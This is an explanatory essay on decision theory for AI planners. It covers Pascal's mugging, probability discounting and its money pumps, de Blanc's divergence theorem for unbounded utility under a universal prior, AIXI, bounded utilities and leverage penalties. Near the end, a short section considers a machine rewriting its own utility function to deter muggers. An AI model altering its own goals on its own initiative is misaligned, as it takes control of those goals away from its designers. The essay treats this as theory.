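Suppose the threshold is Buffon's 1 in 10,000 and a lottery has 20,000 equally likely prizes of $1,001, $1,002 and so on up to $21,000. A ticket is certain to win at least $1,001 and wins about $11,000 on average. Each prize has a probability of 1 in 20,000, which is below the threshold, so outcome discounting removes all of them. The agent cannot put a value on the ticket because no outcomes are left to rescale.

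Kosonen suggests counting outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them. That would help if every ticket won $5,000, because the agent would face one outcome with probability 1, but it doesn't help here, where the prizes all differ. Under this suggestion, the organizers could also make an ordinary lottery unintelligible by varying equal prizes by a cent.

The agent could instead lower its threshold until at least one outcome is likely enough to count. At a threshold of 1 in 20,000, every prize counts and the agent values the ticket correctly. But if the $1,001 prize were very slightly more likely than the others, the agent would stop at a threshold where only that prize counts, and would value the ticket at $1,001. Lowering the threshold also fails when a dart could land on any point of a board and each point has a different prize, because every outcome then has probability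 zero.

A relative threshold handles uneven lotteries better. The agent might ignore an outcome only if it is less than 1/10,000 as probable as the most likely one. But the agent can still end up paying the mugger. Suppose that, if he is lying, the agent has 10¹⁷ equally likely futures, each with a slightly different value. Each then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. The probability that he is telling the truth, 10⁻²⁰, is a thousandth of that, which is above the relative threshold, so the agent takes his offer into account and pays him.

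Another repair caps the total probability that the agent may ignore. The agent ignores outcomes starting with the least probable, and stops before their total probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. In the lottery it may ignore two prizes. Since all 20,000 are equally likely, the rule doesn't determine which two, and the choice matters if one prize is $10 billion, which alone adds $500,000 to the average. The division into outcomes also still matters. A 1-in-5,000 chance of about $10 billion is too large to ignore, but if the organizers split it into four equally likely prizes a dollar apart, the agent may ignore two of them. Nor does a cap restore dominance. With a cap of 3%, the agent in the earlier gamble ignores the $100 prize in both options, values A at $5.05 and B at $5.00, and makes the same mistake as before.

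Tail discounting ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end of the distribution. In the lottery, this removes the two best and two worst prizes. Splitting an outcome into near-identical variants hardly affects the method, because it ignores the same amount of probability however the outcomes are divided.

### Dividing the world into states

State discounting also has a partition problem. If the agent describes states in enough detail, every state has a negligible probability. The natural remedy is to merge states in which the available options yield the same results, but the states then depend on which options the agent is comparing. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine again draws a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores states with a probability below 2%.

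| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Option C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

Between A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a 2% probability, which is high enough that the agent doesn't ignore it. A is worth $20 and B is worth $10, so the agent prefers A. Between B and C, the number 1 is a state by itself, and the agent ignores it. B is then worth $10 and C is worth $1, so the agent prefers B. Between C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays differently in them. The agent ignores both, which leaves C worth $1 and A worth nothing, so it prefers C to A and its preferences are circular.

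If the agent divides the states once for the whole menu, it ignores both numbers and chooses B. But if someone then withdraws C, which the agent had not chosen, it switches to A. Comparing each option separately with doing nothing gives preferences that don't depend on the menu, but makes the agent repeat the mistake from the first gamble.

State discounting can also violate stochastic dominance when the options depend on separate events. Suppose one coin pays $10 on heads (50%), $100 if it lands on its edge (1%) and nothing on tails. A second coin pays the same amounts with chances of 49% and 2%. Both give a 51% chance of at least $10, and the second gives a better chance of $100, so the second dominates. With a threshold of 3%, the agent ignores every combination in which either coin lands on its edge. Given the remaining combinations, the expected payoff is $5.05 for the first coin and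 $5.00 for the second, so the agent prefers the first coin even though it is dominated.

Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that excluding a state distorts choices unrelated to the original risk. An agent that gives a state a probability of zero will not bet on it, whatever the odds. It is also indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

Letting the ignored probabilities break ties handles the last point. Someone choosing between two free launchers for a missile that might deflect an asteroid, one with a 1-in-a-billion chance of success and the other with half that, should take the better one. But *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a post by the research organization Rethink Priorities, asks why an agent that uses these probabilities to choose a launcher should ignore them when deciding whether to launch at all. An agent could also discard dominated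 options before it discounts small probabilities. Kosonen calls this ad hoc, and it doesn't fix the circle above, where no option dominates another.

### Final outcomes or changes?

Tail discounting respects stochastic dominance among gambles with finite expected values. It also can't produce cyclic preferences, because the value it assigns to an option doesn't depend on the alternatives. It is the most promising of the three procedures, but background uncertainty complicates it.

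The mugger's 10³⁰ lives lie in the tail only if the agent has a negligible chance of reaching so good a total otherwise. An agent that gives a 1% chance to a universe with far more value than that cannot ignore the mugger's promise as an extreme outcome, and may pay. Kosonen's remedy is to discount extreme changes from the status quo instead of extreme final totals. The promised gain is then extreme and extremely improbable regardless of how much value exists elsewhere, so the agent ignores it.

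However, an agent that leaves out the background must sometimes violate stochastic dominance. Tarsney's results show that, with a wide enough background, paying the stranger improves the chance of reaching any given total, yet this agent refuses. A discounter must therefore either include the background and pay some muggers, or give up stochastic dominance, the principle that made tail discounting attractive.

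### Kosonen's money pump

Tail discounting also violates independence. Mixing two gambles with a third makes their outcomes less probable, so an outcome that the agent had counted can fall into the tail it ignores. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that this leaves discounters open to exploitation.

In a version with round numbers, the threshold is 1%. The agent holds a ticket that pays $100 if a number drawn from 1 to 100 is 99 or lower, but costs $1 million if the number is 100.

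| | 1–98 | 99 | 100 | Value by tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | $100 | $100 | −$1,000,000 | $100.00 |
| Original ticket after a 50-cent fee | $99.50 | $99.50 | −$1,000,000.50 | $99.50 |
| Ticket that the agent will cancel on 99 or 100 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $98.98 |

1. Before the draw, a dealer offers to leave the agent alone with its ticket for a fee of 50 cents.
2. If the agent refuses, the dealer draws the number. If it is 99 or 100, the dealer says so, without revealing which, and offers to cancel the ticket free of charge.
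3. At that point the agent would face an even chance of losing $1 million. No sensible threshold makes that negligible, so it would cancel.
4. Foreseeing this, the agent knows that refusing the fee really means holding the ticket in the bottom row, worth $98.98. Paying the fee gives it $99.50.
5. The agent pays.

The agent could have kept the original ticket for nothing by declining both offers. Instead, it paid 50 cents and lost a chance to escape a $1 million debt, and it would have done the same had the debt been $1 trillion.

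The discounter might reply that it could never really have had the free ticket, given what it would have done at the second stage. Kosonen answers that the argument is an objection to the preferences themselves, and that an agent with better preferences would have kept its 50 cents.

Resolute choice blocks the money pump because a resolute agent would decline both offers. But if the agent learns that the number is 99 or 100, it must turn down a free way to avoid a 50% risk of losing $1 million, for the sake of a 50% chance of winning $100. Kosonen thinks no reasonable plan could justify this. The example can be changed so that the loss is almost certain at the second stage.

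An agent that never looks ahead also avoids this money pump, since it sees no reason to pay the fee, but the reverse one works on it. Suppose it starts with the ticket in the bottom row and the dealer offers the original ticket for 50 cents. Tail discounting makes that a good deal, so the agent buys it. If the number then turns out to be 99 or 100, the agent accepts a free cancellation and is back where it began, 50 cents poorer.

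Another policy forbids any choice that leads to a plan the agent would reject if it could pick freely among all plans. This gives no guidance, because paying the fee and refusing it both lead to such plans. A narrower policy forbids only paying for what the agent could have for free. This stops the exchange above, but the dealer can get around it by making the paid ticket very slightly different from the free one. It also leaves the agent with the ticket in the bottom row, which the agent ranks below the one it refused to pay for.

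### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, starts from lotteries like the one with 20,000 prizes. The discounter needs a procedure that distinguishes improbable outcomes worth ignoring from those that matter. Cibinel argues that any such procedure will either give fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected value maximization or produce circular preferences. According to Cibinel, tail discounting faces this dilemma too, and letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

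An agent that uses the relative threshold handles the lottery sensibly, but pays the mugger once it describes the rest of its future in enough detail. State discounting with pairwise comparisons produces cyclic preferences.

Tail discounting avoids cyclic preferences, so it should be fanatical in some cases. Suppose humanity has an even chance of a future containing 10³⁰ happy lives, and an agent can either save one life for certain or raise that chance by 10⁻²⁰. Tail discounting removes only a small slice of probability from each end of the distribution, and this change occurs in the middle. The agent therefore counts the full expected gain of ten billion lives and lets the person die. An agent that used state discounting would save the person, because its help would bring about the large future only in a state with probability 10⁻²⁰, which it would ignore.

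How bad this is depends on why someone wants to ignore small probabilities. Someone who objects to staking everything on a remote prize can accept the verdict, since the great future was already as likely as not. Monton's reasoning suggests this response. But someone who objects to sacrificing a person for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of making any difference will find tail discounting no better than what it replaced. The dilemma is most serious for the second group, and the mugging gives no reason to think they are confused.

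### When ignored risks add up

Suppose a company can cut a safety check from each of 10,000 operations. Each omission saves $10 and carries an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 million. At Buffon's threshold, a manager who considers the operations one at a time ignores the danger every time. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. To save $100,000, the company has accepted an expected loss of more than $9 million.

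The same thing can happen across agents. Rethink Priorities describes a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell in which an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth unless someone deflects it. A billion people can each launch a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent 1-in-a-billion chance of success. The chance of survival is about 63% if everyone launches, but nobody will launch if they all ignore chances below 1 in 100 million.

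The same problem can arise when a risk is spread across many people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each bystander enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, although the bullet will probably hit somebody. An agent that considers each person separately and ignores their small chance of being hit will conclude that the shot is good for everyone.

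Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem like this in 2016, and Smith and Monton both replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The manager should evaluate the policy of skipping checks, whose 9.5% risk is far above the threshold. This answer is good, though limited, and it also protects the agent from the opposite mistake of taking a hopeless gamble in small steps. With a threshold just below 1%, an agent might accept a 1% chance of $10 at the risk of a cent, then exchange the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million. Each step looks favorable, but the whole sequence offers a one-in-a-million chance of the final prize and almost certainly loses money. An agent that judged the whole policy would ignore that chance and decline.

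Looking at whole policies also doesn't automatically bring back the problem of Pascal's mugging. The manager's risks add up because they are independent. If 10,000 muggers all claim the same magical powers, their stories are likely to be true or false together, so the chance that at least one will deliver is hardly greater than the chance that a single mugger will. Kosonen imagines Satan offering humanity a bet every fifty years for a billion years, with torture for everyone after each loss and a vast paradise after a win. The chance of ever winning is one in a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros), so a discounter who considers all 20 million bets together will still refuse.

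An agent that evaluates choices together still has to decide which ones to group. Suppose a manager ignores risks below 1 in 10,000. Ten unchecked operations carry a combined risk slightly below that threshold, and eleven carry slightly more, so the manager will ignore every batch if they are reviewed in tens and none if they are reviewed in elevens. This is the partition problem again, applied to decisions instead of outcomes. In the asteroid case, the right grouping includes the choices of strangers, so whether someone should launch depends on how many launchers exist elsewhere, even though the missiles work independently. Kosonen counts this as a further drawback.

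Discounting also has less effect when an agent evaluates decisions in larger groups. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that, over a long enough series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer a policy of always maximizing expected value. Evaluating the whole plan also does not help against Kosonen's pump, because the best plan under tail discounting is to decline both offers, which means turning down the free cancellation.

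### Unreliable estimates and known facts

So far the discounter has ignored small probabilities simply because they are small. Rethink Priorities defends a narrower practice, in which an agent may round a probability down to zero when it lies below the resolution of the agent's evidence. A player who knows that a roulette wheel is fair knows that its chance of landing on 12 is exactly 1 in 38. But the 10⁻²⁰ in the mugging reflects the agent's doubts about how the world works, and no evidence could distinguish it from 10⁻¹⁹ or 10⁻²³.

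This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because the limits of the evidence set it. The agent must also take each asteroid missile into account, because its chance of success is known, but can still neglect the mugger's promise. A simple cutoff would treat the two cases alike. Kaczmarek similarly proposes ignoring outcomes that require outlandish models of the world.

The defense doesn't apply to small probabilities that are known. In the St. Petersburg game, the chance of a hundred flips is exactly 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and anyone who thinks a player should ignore it needs a different reason.

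It is also unclear why a vague probability should count as zero. Evidence too weak to distinguish 10⁻²⁰ from zero is also too weak to distinguish it from 10⁻¹⁵. Even a probability of 10⁻²⁵, multiplied by the 10³⁰ lives on offer, gives an expected value of 100,000 lives. Doubts about an estimate can also raise it. An agent that settles on 10⁻²⁰ but gives a 1% chance to the right figure being 10⁻¹² should take the weighted average, which is about 10⁻¹⁴, a million times its first estimate. The unreliability of these estimates is a good reason to distrust the calculation that favors paying, but justifying a definite refusal takes a further argument, either that imprecise probabilities leave the agent free to choose or that something other than the evidence should keep the probability low.

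Another epistemic defense allows the agent to treat what it knows as certain. Most people would say they know the stranger won't save 10³⁰ lives. If the agent knows this too, it can set that possibility aside before calculating anything, and it needs no threshold for ignoring small probabilities.

New evidence can make an agent lose knowledge, however, and Kosonen shows that this allows another money pump. Suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket that pays a modest sum for guessing at least five of seven numbers, and a jackpot ticket pays a fortune for guessing all seven. The agent knows that the jackpot ticket will lose, but doesn't know this about its own. If it later learns that it guessed five numbers correctly, it will no longer know that the jackpot ticket will lose, and will swap its modest prize for that ticket. For now it considers the jackpot ticket worthless, so it pays to prevent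 the swap, even though it could keep its own ticket for free by declining.

The agent could avoid this if knowing something always meant knowing that one knows it. Then it could not know that the first ticket will lose while being unsure whether it will still know this after seeing tomorrow's evidence. But many ordinary claims to knowledge would not meet this requirement.

The defense also needs an account of when an agent knows that an improbable event won't happen. If a high enough probability is enough for knowledge, an agent facing the lottery with 20,000 prizes may know of each prize that it won't come up, while also knowing that one of them will. If no probability short of certainty is enough, the agent doesn't know that a St. Petersburg game will end within a hundred flips, and the game again has infinite expected value.

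## Can an agent with a universal prior have unbounded utility?

The mugging example assumes that the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to the stranger's story. A machine that plans needs a general method for assigning such probabilities, including to stories nobody has told before. The best-known theoretical method is the universal prior. But if the agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every action under this prior is undefined. This is a worse problem than paying muggers, because the agent can't use expected utility to choose at all.

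### The universal prior and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964 for predicting the next item in a sequence. Each hypothesis is a computer program that generates a sequence, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A 20-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 30-bit program might print 01 five times and then only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so the predictor expects a zero next. Each new digit eliminates the programs that got it wrong. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015).

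AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, applies the same idea to action. Each of its hypotheses is a program for an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. For each policy, AIXI calculates the expected discounted reward in every environment, averages the results using the prior weights, and follows the policy with the highest average. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, because its hypotheses arguably include the most general environments. Nobody can run AIXI exactly, since no algorithm can tell which programs will keep producing output, but it precisely models a planner that rules out almost nothing.

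### De Blanc's theorem

In the 2007 theorem, de Blanc reduces the environment to an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent puts in a number, gets one back, and cares about the number it gets. It has tested finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data.
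- Some computable function gives a positive lower bound on the probability of each of these hypotheses.
- The agent's utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is never below that of some computable function that is also unbounded.

Under these assumptions, the sum that defines the expected utility of the new input does not converge. The sum always converges when the utility function is bounded. A computable utility function therefore gives the agent well-defined expected utilities if and only if the function is bounded.

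The proof depends on how large a number a short program can output. Suppose all programs are listed in order, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function f can stay at or above B. If one did, someone could write a program that looks up its own position p in the list, computes f(p) and outputs f(p) + 1. B(p) would then be at least f(p) + 1, which contradicts the assumption. B must also exceed every computable function infinitely often, because if there were only finitely many exceptions, adding a large enough constant to f would remove them.

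The rest of the proof turns these huge outputs into hypotheses about the environment:

1. Take the program that outputs B(n).
2. Build from it a hypothesis that matches all the agent's data so far. For the new input, the hypothesis computes B(n), then searches for a number whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(n), and returns that number.
3. This construction is mechanical, so by the second assumption the probability of the new hypothesis is at least 1/q(n), where q is a computable function.
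4. For infinitely many n, B(n) is at least q(n). For each of these, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value.

A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't settle on a total.

The theorem rules out several natural repairs. A utility function that rises very slowly doesn't help. If utility is the logarithm of the number of lives, the search in step 2 continues until it finds enough lives. A harsher penalty on long programs doesn't help as long as the penalty is computable, because B also outgrows its inverse. The theorem doesn't apply to a leverage penalty, which depends on the output itself and so has no computable lower bound. More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of data and then do something extravagant.

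### Repeated interaction

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents like AIXI, which make many choices and learn as they go. At each step the agent acts and receives a perception, and its utility function assigns a value to each infinite sequence of perceptions. If utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below in this way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

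The proof uses environments that replay the agent's history so far and then produce an extremely valuable sequence of perceptions whatever the agent does. These environments treat all policies alike, but slightly longer programs produce the same sequence only if the agent takes a particular next action. The difference in expected utility between two policies that disagree about the next action therefore also fails to converge, rather than cancelling out.

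De Blanc thinks the theorem's most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on perceptions. This is like supposing that a person cares about their perception of family and friends rather than the people themselves. If utility depends on something else, the theorem doesn't apply, though expected utilities may still diverge.

De Blanc mentions other ways to keep expected utility finite. The agent could consider fewer environments. If it considered only programs that halt within a million steps, for example, there would be a largest possible output, but the agent would be certain that nothing larger could exist. Its utility function could also be uncomputable. Suppose utility equals the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions, and the program at position i in the list has probability 2⁻ⁱ. Specifying position i takes only about log₂ i bits, so the utility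 of that program's output can't be much higher than log₂ i, and the expected utility is finite. But the agent couldn't calculate this utility, and it's hard to see why anyone would want to maximize it. De Blanc suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest approach.

Giving up numerical utilities doesn't remove the difficulty. A forum post titled *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction from preferences alone. In a version with lives, the agent prefers an even chance of tripling any number of lives to having that number for certain, and prefers an even chance of one life to none. Consider this lottery:

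| Lives | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |

We now replace every prize with an even chance of the next prize up or nothing. The agent regards each replacement as an improvement. But the chance of one life is now half of 1/2, which is 1/4, the chance of three lives is half of 1/4, and so on. The new lottery is identical to the old one, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

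The agent can avoid this problem by denying that a lottery with infinitely many prizes gets better whenever every prize does. A comment on the post suggests a less drastic solution, which is to allow unbounded utility as long as extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. The universal prior doesn't satisfy this condition. Another comment describes a short program that picks a utility level at random, with the odds of the St. Petersburg game, and then searches for an outcome at least that good. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that use chance in this way. This one has a fixed positive weight and an infinite expected utility, so it alone makes the agent's overall expectation infinite or undefined.

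### Why standard AIXI avoids the problem

AIXI normally maximizes γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …, where each reward r comes from a bounded range and the discount weights γ have a finite sum, so the value of a history is bounded. If every history is worth between 0 and 1, each environment adds at most its prior weight to the expected return, and these weights sum to at most 1. The hypotheses still include extravagant programs, but none can produce a history worth more than 1.

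The limit protects AIXI only from threats that its prior makes improbable. The prior's weights depend on the programming language used to write the hypotheses, and some languages make strange environments easy to describe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* constructs a "dogmatic" prior that gives heavy weight to environments in which any departure from a chosen policy ends all future reward. AIXI then sticks to that policy as long as its expected future rewards don't fall too close to zero, even if the true environment contains no such punishment. A predictor with a bad prior recovers because each wrong prediction lowers the weight of the programs that made it, but AIXI never departs from the policy, so it never learns that the punishment doesn't exist.

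Another of these priors makes every policy equally good for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this result fails if the horizon grows while the prior stays the same. A bound on utility thus guarantees that the expectations exist, but whether they are sensible still depends on the prior.

### Other goals, and hypotheses that stop predicting

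In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means that the longer a history gets, the less later events can change its utility. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function.

This result is compatible with de Blanc's because the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, so a continuous utility function must be bounded. If it were unbounded, at least one first step would leave the range of possible utilities unbounded, then at least one second step after it, and so on forever. Histories that match the resulting infinite history for any given number of steps would still have unbounded utilities, so the function wouldn't be continuous. The theorem therefore allows AIXI to have many new goals, but none with unbounded utility.

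Bounded utility alone doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t yields utility 1 − 1/t. Without discounting, waiting one more step before pressing always gives slightly more, so there is no best time to press, and an agent that always waits gets nothing.

Some programs predict a finite stretch of history and then produce no more output. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI has to include them, and the probabilities of its next percept can add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. They evaluate each policy by its worst case, assigning the missing probability to whichever continuations have the lowest utility.

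The interpretation can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the predictions have an even chance of stopping before the payment arrives. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

| Policy | Value if stopping means death | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

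Every reward in this environment is either 1 or 2, so the worst that can follow a failed prediction is a reward of 1 at each step. Action 2 then guarantees at least as much reward as action 1 and sometimes yields more. If a reward of 0 were possible, the worst continuation would be zeros forever, which is worth the same as death, and the two readings would be equivalent. When all rewards are negative, an agent that counts death as zero would prefer death to survival.

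Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and they grant that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The worst-case reading has a computational advantage, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate a policy's value from below, which isn't always possible on the death reading. But the worst-case reading needs a lower limit on utility, because otherwise any missing probability could make the worst case infinitely bad.

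### How a bound stops the mugger

A simple bounded utility function for gains is

u(v) = v / (v + c)

where c is a positive constant that sets the scale. Utility starts at 0, reaches ½ when v equals c, and approaches 1 without getting there. A chance p of a prize V is worth p × V/(V + c), which is less than p however large V is. If p is below ½, the gamble is therefore worth less than ½, and the agent prefers a sure gain of c.

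By the same reasoning, a sure gain of s beats every prize whose probability is at most s/(s + c). The table uses a scale of one million lives.

| Lives saved for certain | Chance at or below which no prize is large enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.0999% |
| 1 million | 50% |
| 100 million | 99.01% |

The five dollars would otherwise save 0.00135 of a life, so the agent pays the stranger only if it thinks the chance that the stranger will deliver is above about 1.35 × 10⁻⁹. An agent that puts that chance at 10⁻²⁰ keeps its money.

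Unlike methods that discount small probabilities, a bounded utility function lets an agent satisfy transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance together. It also makes the value of the St. Petersburg game finite, which blocks the money pump against fanatics. Kosonen notes that standard axiomatizations of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded. Someone building a machine can choose a bounded utility function for it, though a person who cares about every extra life equally may not be able to adopt one at will.

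### Caution near the top, recklessness near the bottom

Beckstead and Thomas show how cautious a bounded agent can become with a series of upgrades to a raffle. The raffle starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Each upgrade multiplies the main prize by ten, but in 1% of wins the mechanism fails and the raffle saves only 999 lives after the first upgrade, and one fewer after each further upgrade.

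With a scale of one million lives, the agent accepts eleven upgrades and refuses the twelfth. The twelfth would give it a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives instead of 10¹⁴, and a 0.1% chance of saving 988 lives instead of 989. The agent refuses because the extra 900 trillion lives in the main prize would add about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to expected utility, while the one life lost from the fallback would subtract about 10.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.

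For losses, the matching function is u(v) = v/(|v| + c), which never falls below −1. An agent with this function becomes reckless when things are already bad. Suppose it must choose between losing 100 million lives for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of losing nobody and a 99% chance of losing some larger number. The sure loss has a utility of about −0.9901. The gamble's expected utility can't fall below −0.99, so the agent takes it, no matter how many people would die if it failed.

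Kosonen gives a stranger example, in which an agent chooses between two options that depend on a coin toss. The first creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. The second creates far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. Suppose that a lollipop is worth a millionth of a life, the scale is again one million lives, and the first option creates 10¹⁹ unhappy lives on heads. The extra lollipop adds about 10⁻¹² to utility on tails, while any number of further unhappy lives subtracts at most 10⁻¹³ on heads, so the agent chooses the second option. People who can accept a limit on goodness may still object to a limit on badness, because it seems wrong that extra suffering should matter less when there is already a great deal of it.

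### Choosing the scale

A commenter on *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objects that the limits are arbitrary, and that the mugging still works if they are wide enough. With the function above, the mugger can name a large enough prize whenever c exceeds about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ lives. Making c very small is also a mistake, because an agent in the position of Barrett's donor would fund the research instead of saving 1,000 lives only if c is above about 111. These two cases leave a range of fifteen orders of magnitude for c, and neither gives a reason to choose one value in that range over another.

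If utility applies to total value, the threshold also depends on how much value the agent believes the world already contains. If that is W lives' worth, the threshold for a sure gain of s becomes s/(W + s + c). A larger W reduces the utility added by saving a child and by the mugger's prize, but it reduces the first by a larger factor. With W at 10²⁰, the threshold for the five dollars falls to about 1.35 × 10⁻²³, so an agent with a scale of only one million lives pays the mugger. The designer could avoid this dependence by applying the function only to changes from the status quo, but with enough background uncertainty the agent would then violate stochastic dominance, as discounters do when they leave out the background.

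### Adding up separate people's good

Bounded utility also conflicts with the idea that what is better for each person is better overall. Suppose 1,000 people can each have one happy year for certain, or each have a 50% chance of 2.5 happy years and a 50% chance of none. The gamble gives each person 1.25 happy years in expectation. An agent values the total number of happy years by the same function, with c set to 1,000 years.

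| Option | Total happy years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One year each for certain | 1,000 | 0.500 |
| One coin decides for everyone | 2,500 or 0, equally likely | 0.357 |
| A separate coin for each person | Close to 1,250 | about 0.555 |

The agent accepts the gamble if each person has a separate coin and refuses it if they share one, although each person's prospects are the same in both cases. When they share a coin, it picks the option that gives every person fewer expected years. Kosonen proves more generally that anyone who ranks outcomes by total well-being and uses a bounded utility function for decisions will sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

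A defender can reply that the shared coin is worse because it might leave everyone with nothing. Tarsney uses the example of the two escape ships to defend this kind of concern for the world as a whole. Someone who accepts Tarsney's judgment about that example will tolerate this drawback, but a designer who wants the machine to serve each person's interests separately has a strong reason to look for another approach.

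### Could an agent make itself immune?

A machine might rewrite its own utility function to deter muggers, as a paperclip maker might to deter a blackmailer. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, this works only if other agents can at least partly observe the utility function, and a machine far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make the change.

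Writing the new function would also be difficult. The paper notes that blackmail is hard to define in a way that excludes ordinary bargaining, such as a barista who won't hand over a latte without payment. A general bound would avoid the need to define blackmail, but it would make the machine give up long shots that involve no mugger, such as Wilkinson's positronium research. By its old utility function, those losses might far outweigh whatever it gained by deterring threats. An agent with a universal prior and unbounded utility couldn't make that comparison, because the expected utility of changing itself would be as undefined as that of any other action, so its designer would have to set the bound before it began to plan.

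## Can a prior that penalizes large influence answer Pascal's mugging?

A leverage penalty changes the agent's beliefs about its own place in the world but not its values, even if they have no upper limit. The economist Robin Hanson suggested the idea in 2007 in response to Yudkowsky's post about the mugging. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by the writer Gwern, explains the reasoning with a mugger who threatens 20 quadrillion people. If the threat is real, the agent is the only one of those 20 quadrillion who has met such a mugger. Before looking at any evidence, it should therefore put the chance of being that person at about 1 in 20 quadrillion.

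### Counting the people with influence

*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the argument more exact. Suppose that at most ten events can settle any one person's fate, and that at most ten people can be responsible for each event. Then at most 100 people are responsible for any one person's fate, so a population of M contains at most 100M pairs of a responsible person and an affected person. Someone responsible for X fates appears in X of these pairs, so at most 100M/X people can be responsible for that many. A randomly chosen person's chance of being one of them is at most 100/X, however large the population is.

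The factor of 100 makes little difference, so the penalty for influence over N people is roughly 1/N. Let p be the probability the agent would give the stranger's story if it ignored the size of the promise. Let R be the strength of any further evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is if the story is true than if it is false. As long as the resulting probability is small,

probability that the story is true ≈ p × R / N

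expected lives saved by paying ≈ (p × R / N) × N = p × R

The number of lives cancels, so a larger promise doesn't help the stranger, but better evidence does. If p is 10⁻²⁰, the agent pays once R exceeds about 1.35 × 10¹⁷, because the five dollars would otherwise save 0.00135 of a life.

### Why complexity has to count too

A leverage penalty alone isn't enough to answer Pascal's mugging. Suppose the agent gives a promise to save N lives a probability of exactly 1/N, so that every promise is worth one expected life. Yudkowsky imagines such an agent haggling. It finds five dollars too much for one expected life and asks the mugger to save N/500 people for a penny instead. The probability rises to 500/N, so the smaller promise is still worth one expected life, and the agent pays the penny.

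Worse, every possible value of N adds one life to the expected value of paying, so the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, has no limit. The numbers 1/N also add up to more than 1, so they can't all be probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses.

Adding a complexity penalty solves both problems. If a hypothesis has weight w, based on the length of its program, and gives the agent influence over N people, the agent assigns it a probability of w/N, so it contributes w/N × N = w lives to the expectation. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the total is finite, even if N grows far faster than w shrinks.

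Yudkowsky also asks whether any reality could match these probabilities. His best candidate is a version of the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists. Each universe would get an amount of reality that depends on how simple its program is, and would divide that amount equally among its parts. Yudkowsky treats this as a sign that the two penalties are consistent with each other, not as a claim about the world, and calls the overall problem wide open.

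De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the combined penalty, because the theorem assumes that some computable function bounds the agent's probabilities from below. Under the penalty, every computable hypothesis that fits the agent's data still has positive probability, but no such bound exists. If one did, there would be a computable function q such that the hypothesis built from program n always had probability at least 1/q(n). That hypothesis puts at least B(n) lives at stake, where B is the function from de Blanc's proof that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The penalty caps the hypothesis's probability at 1/B(n), so B(n) could never exceed q(n), which contradicts the definition of B.

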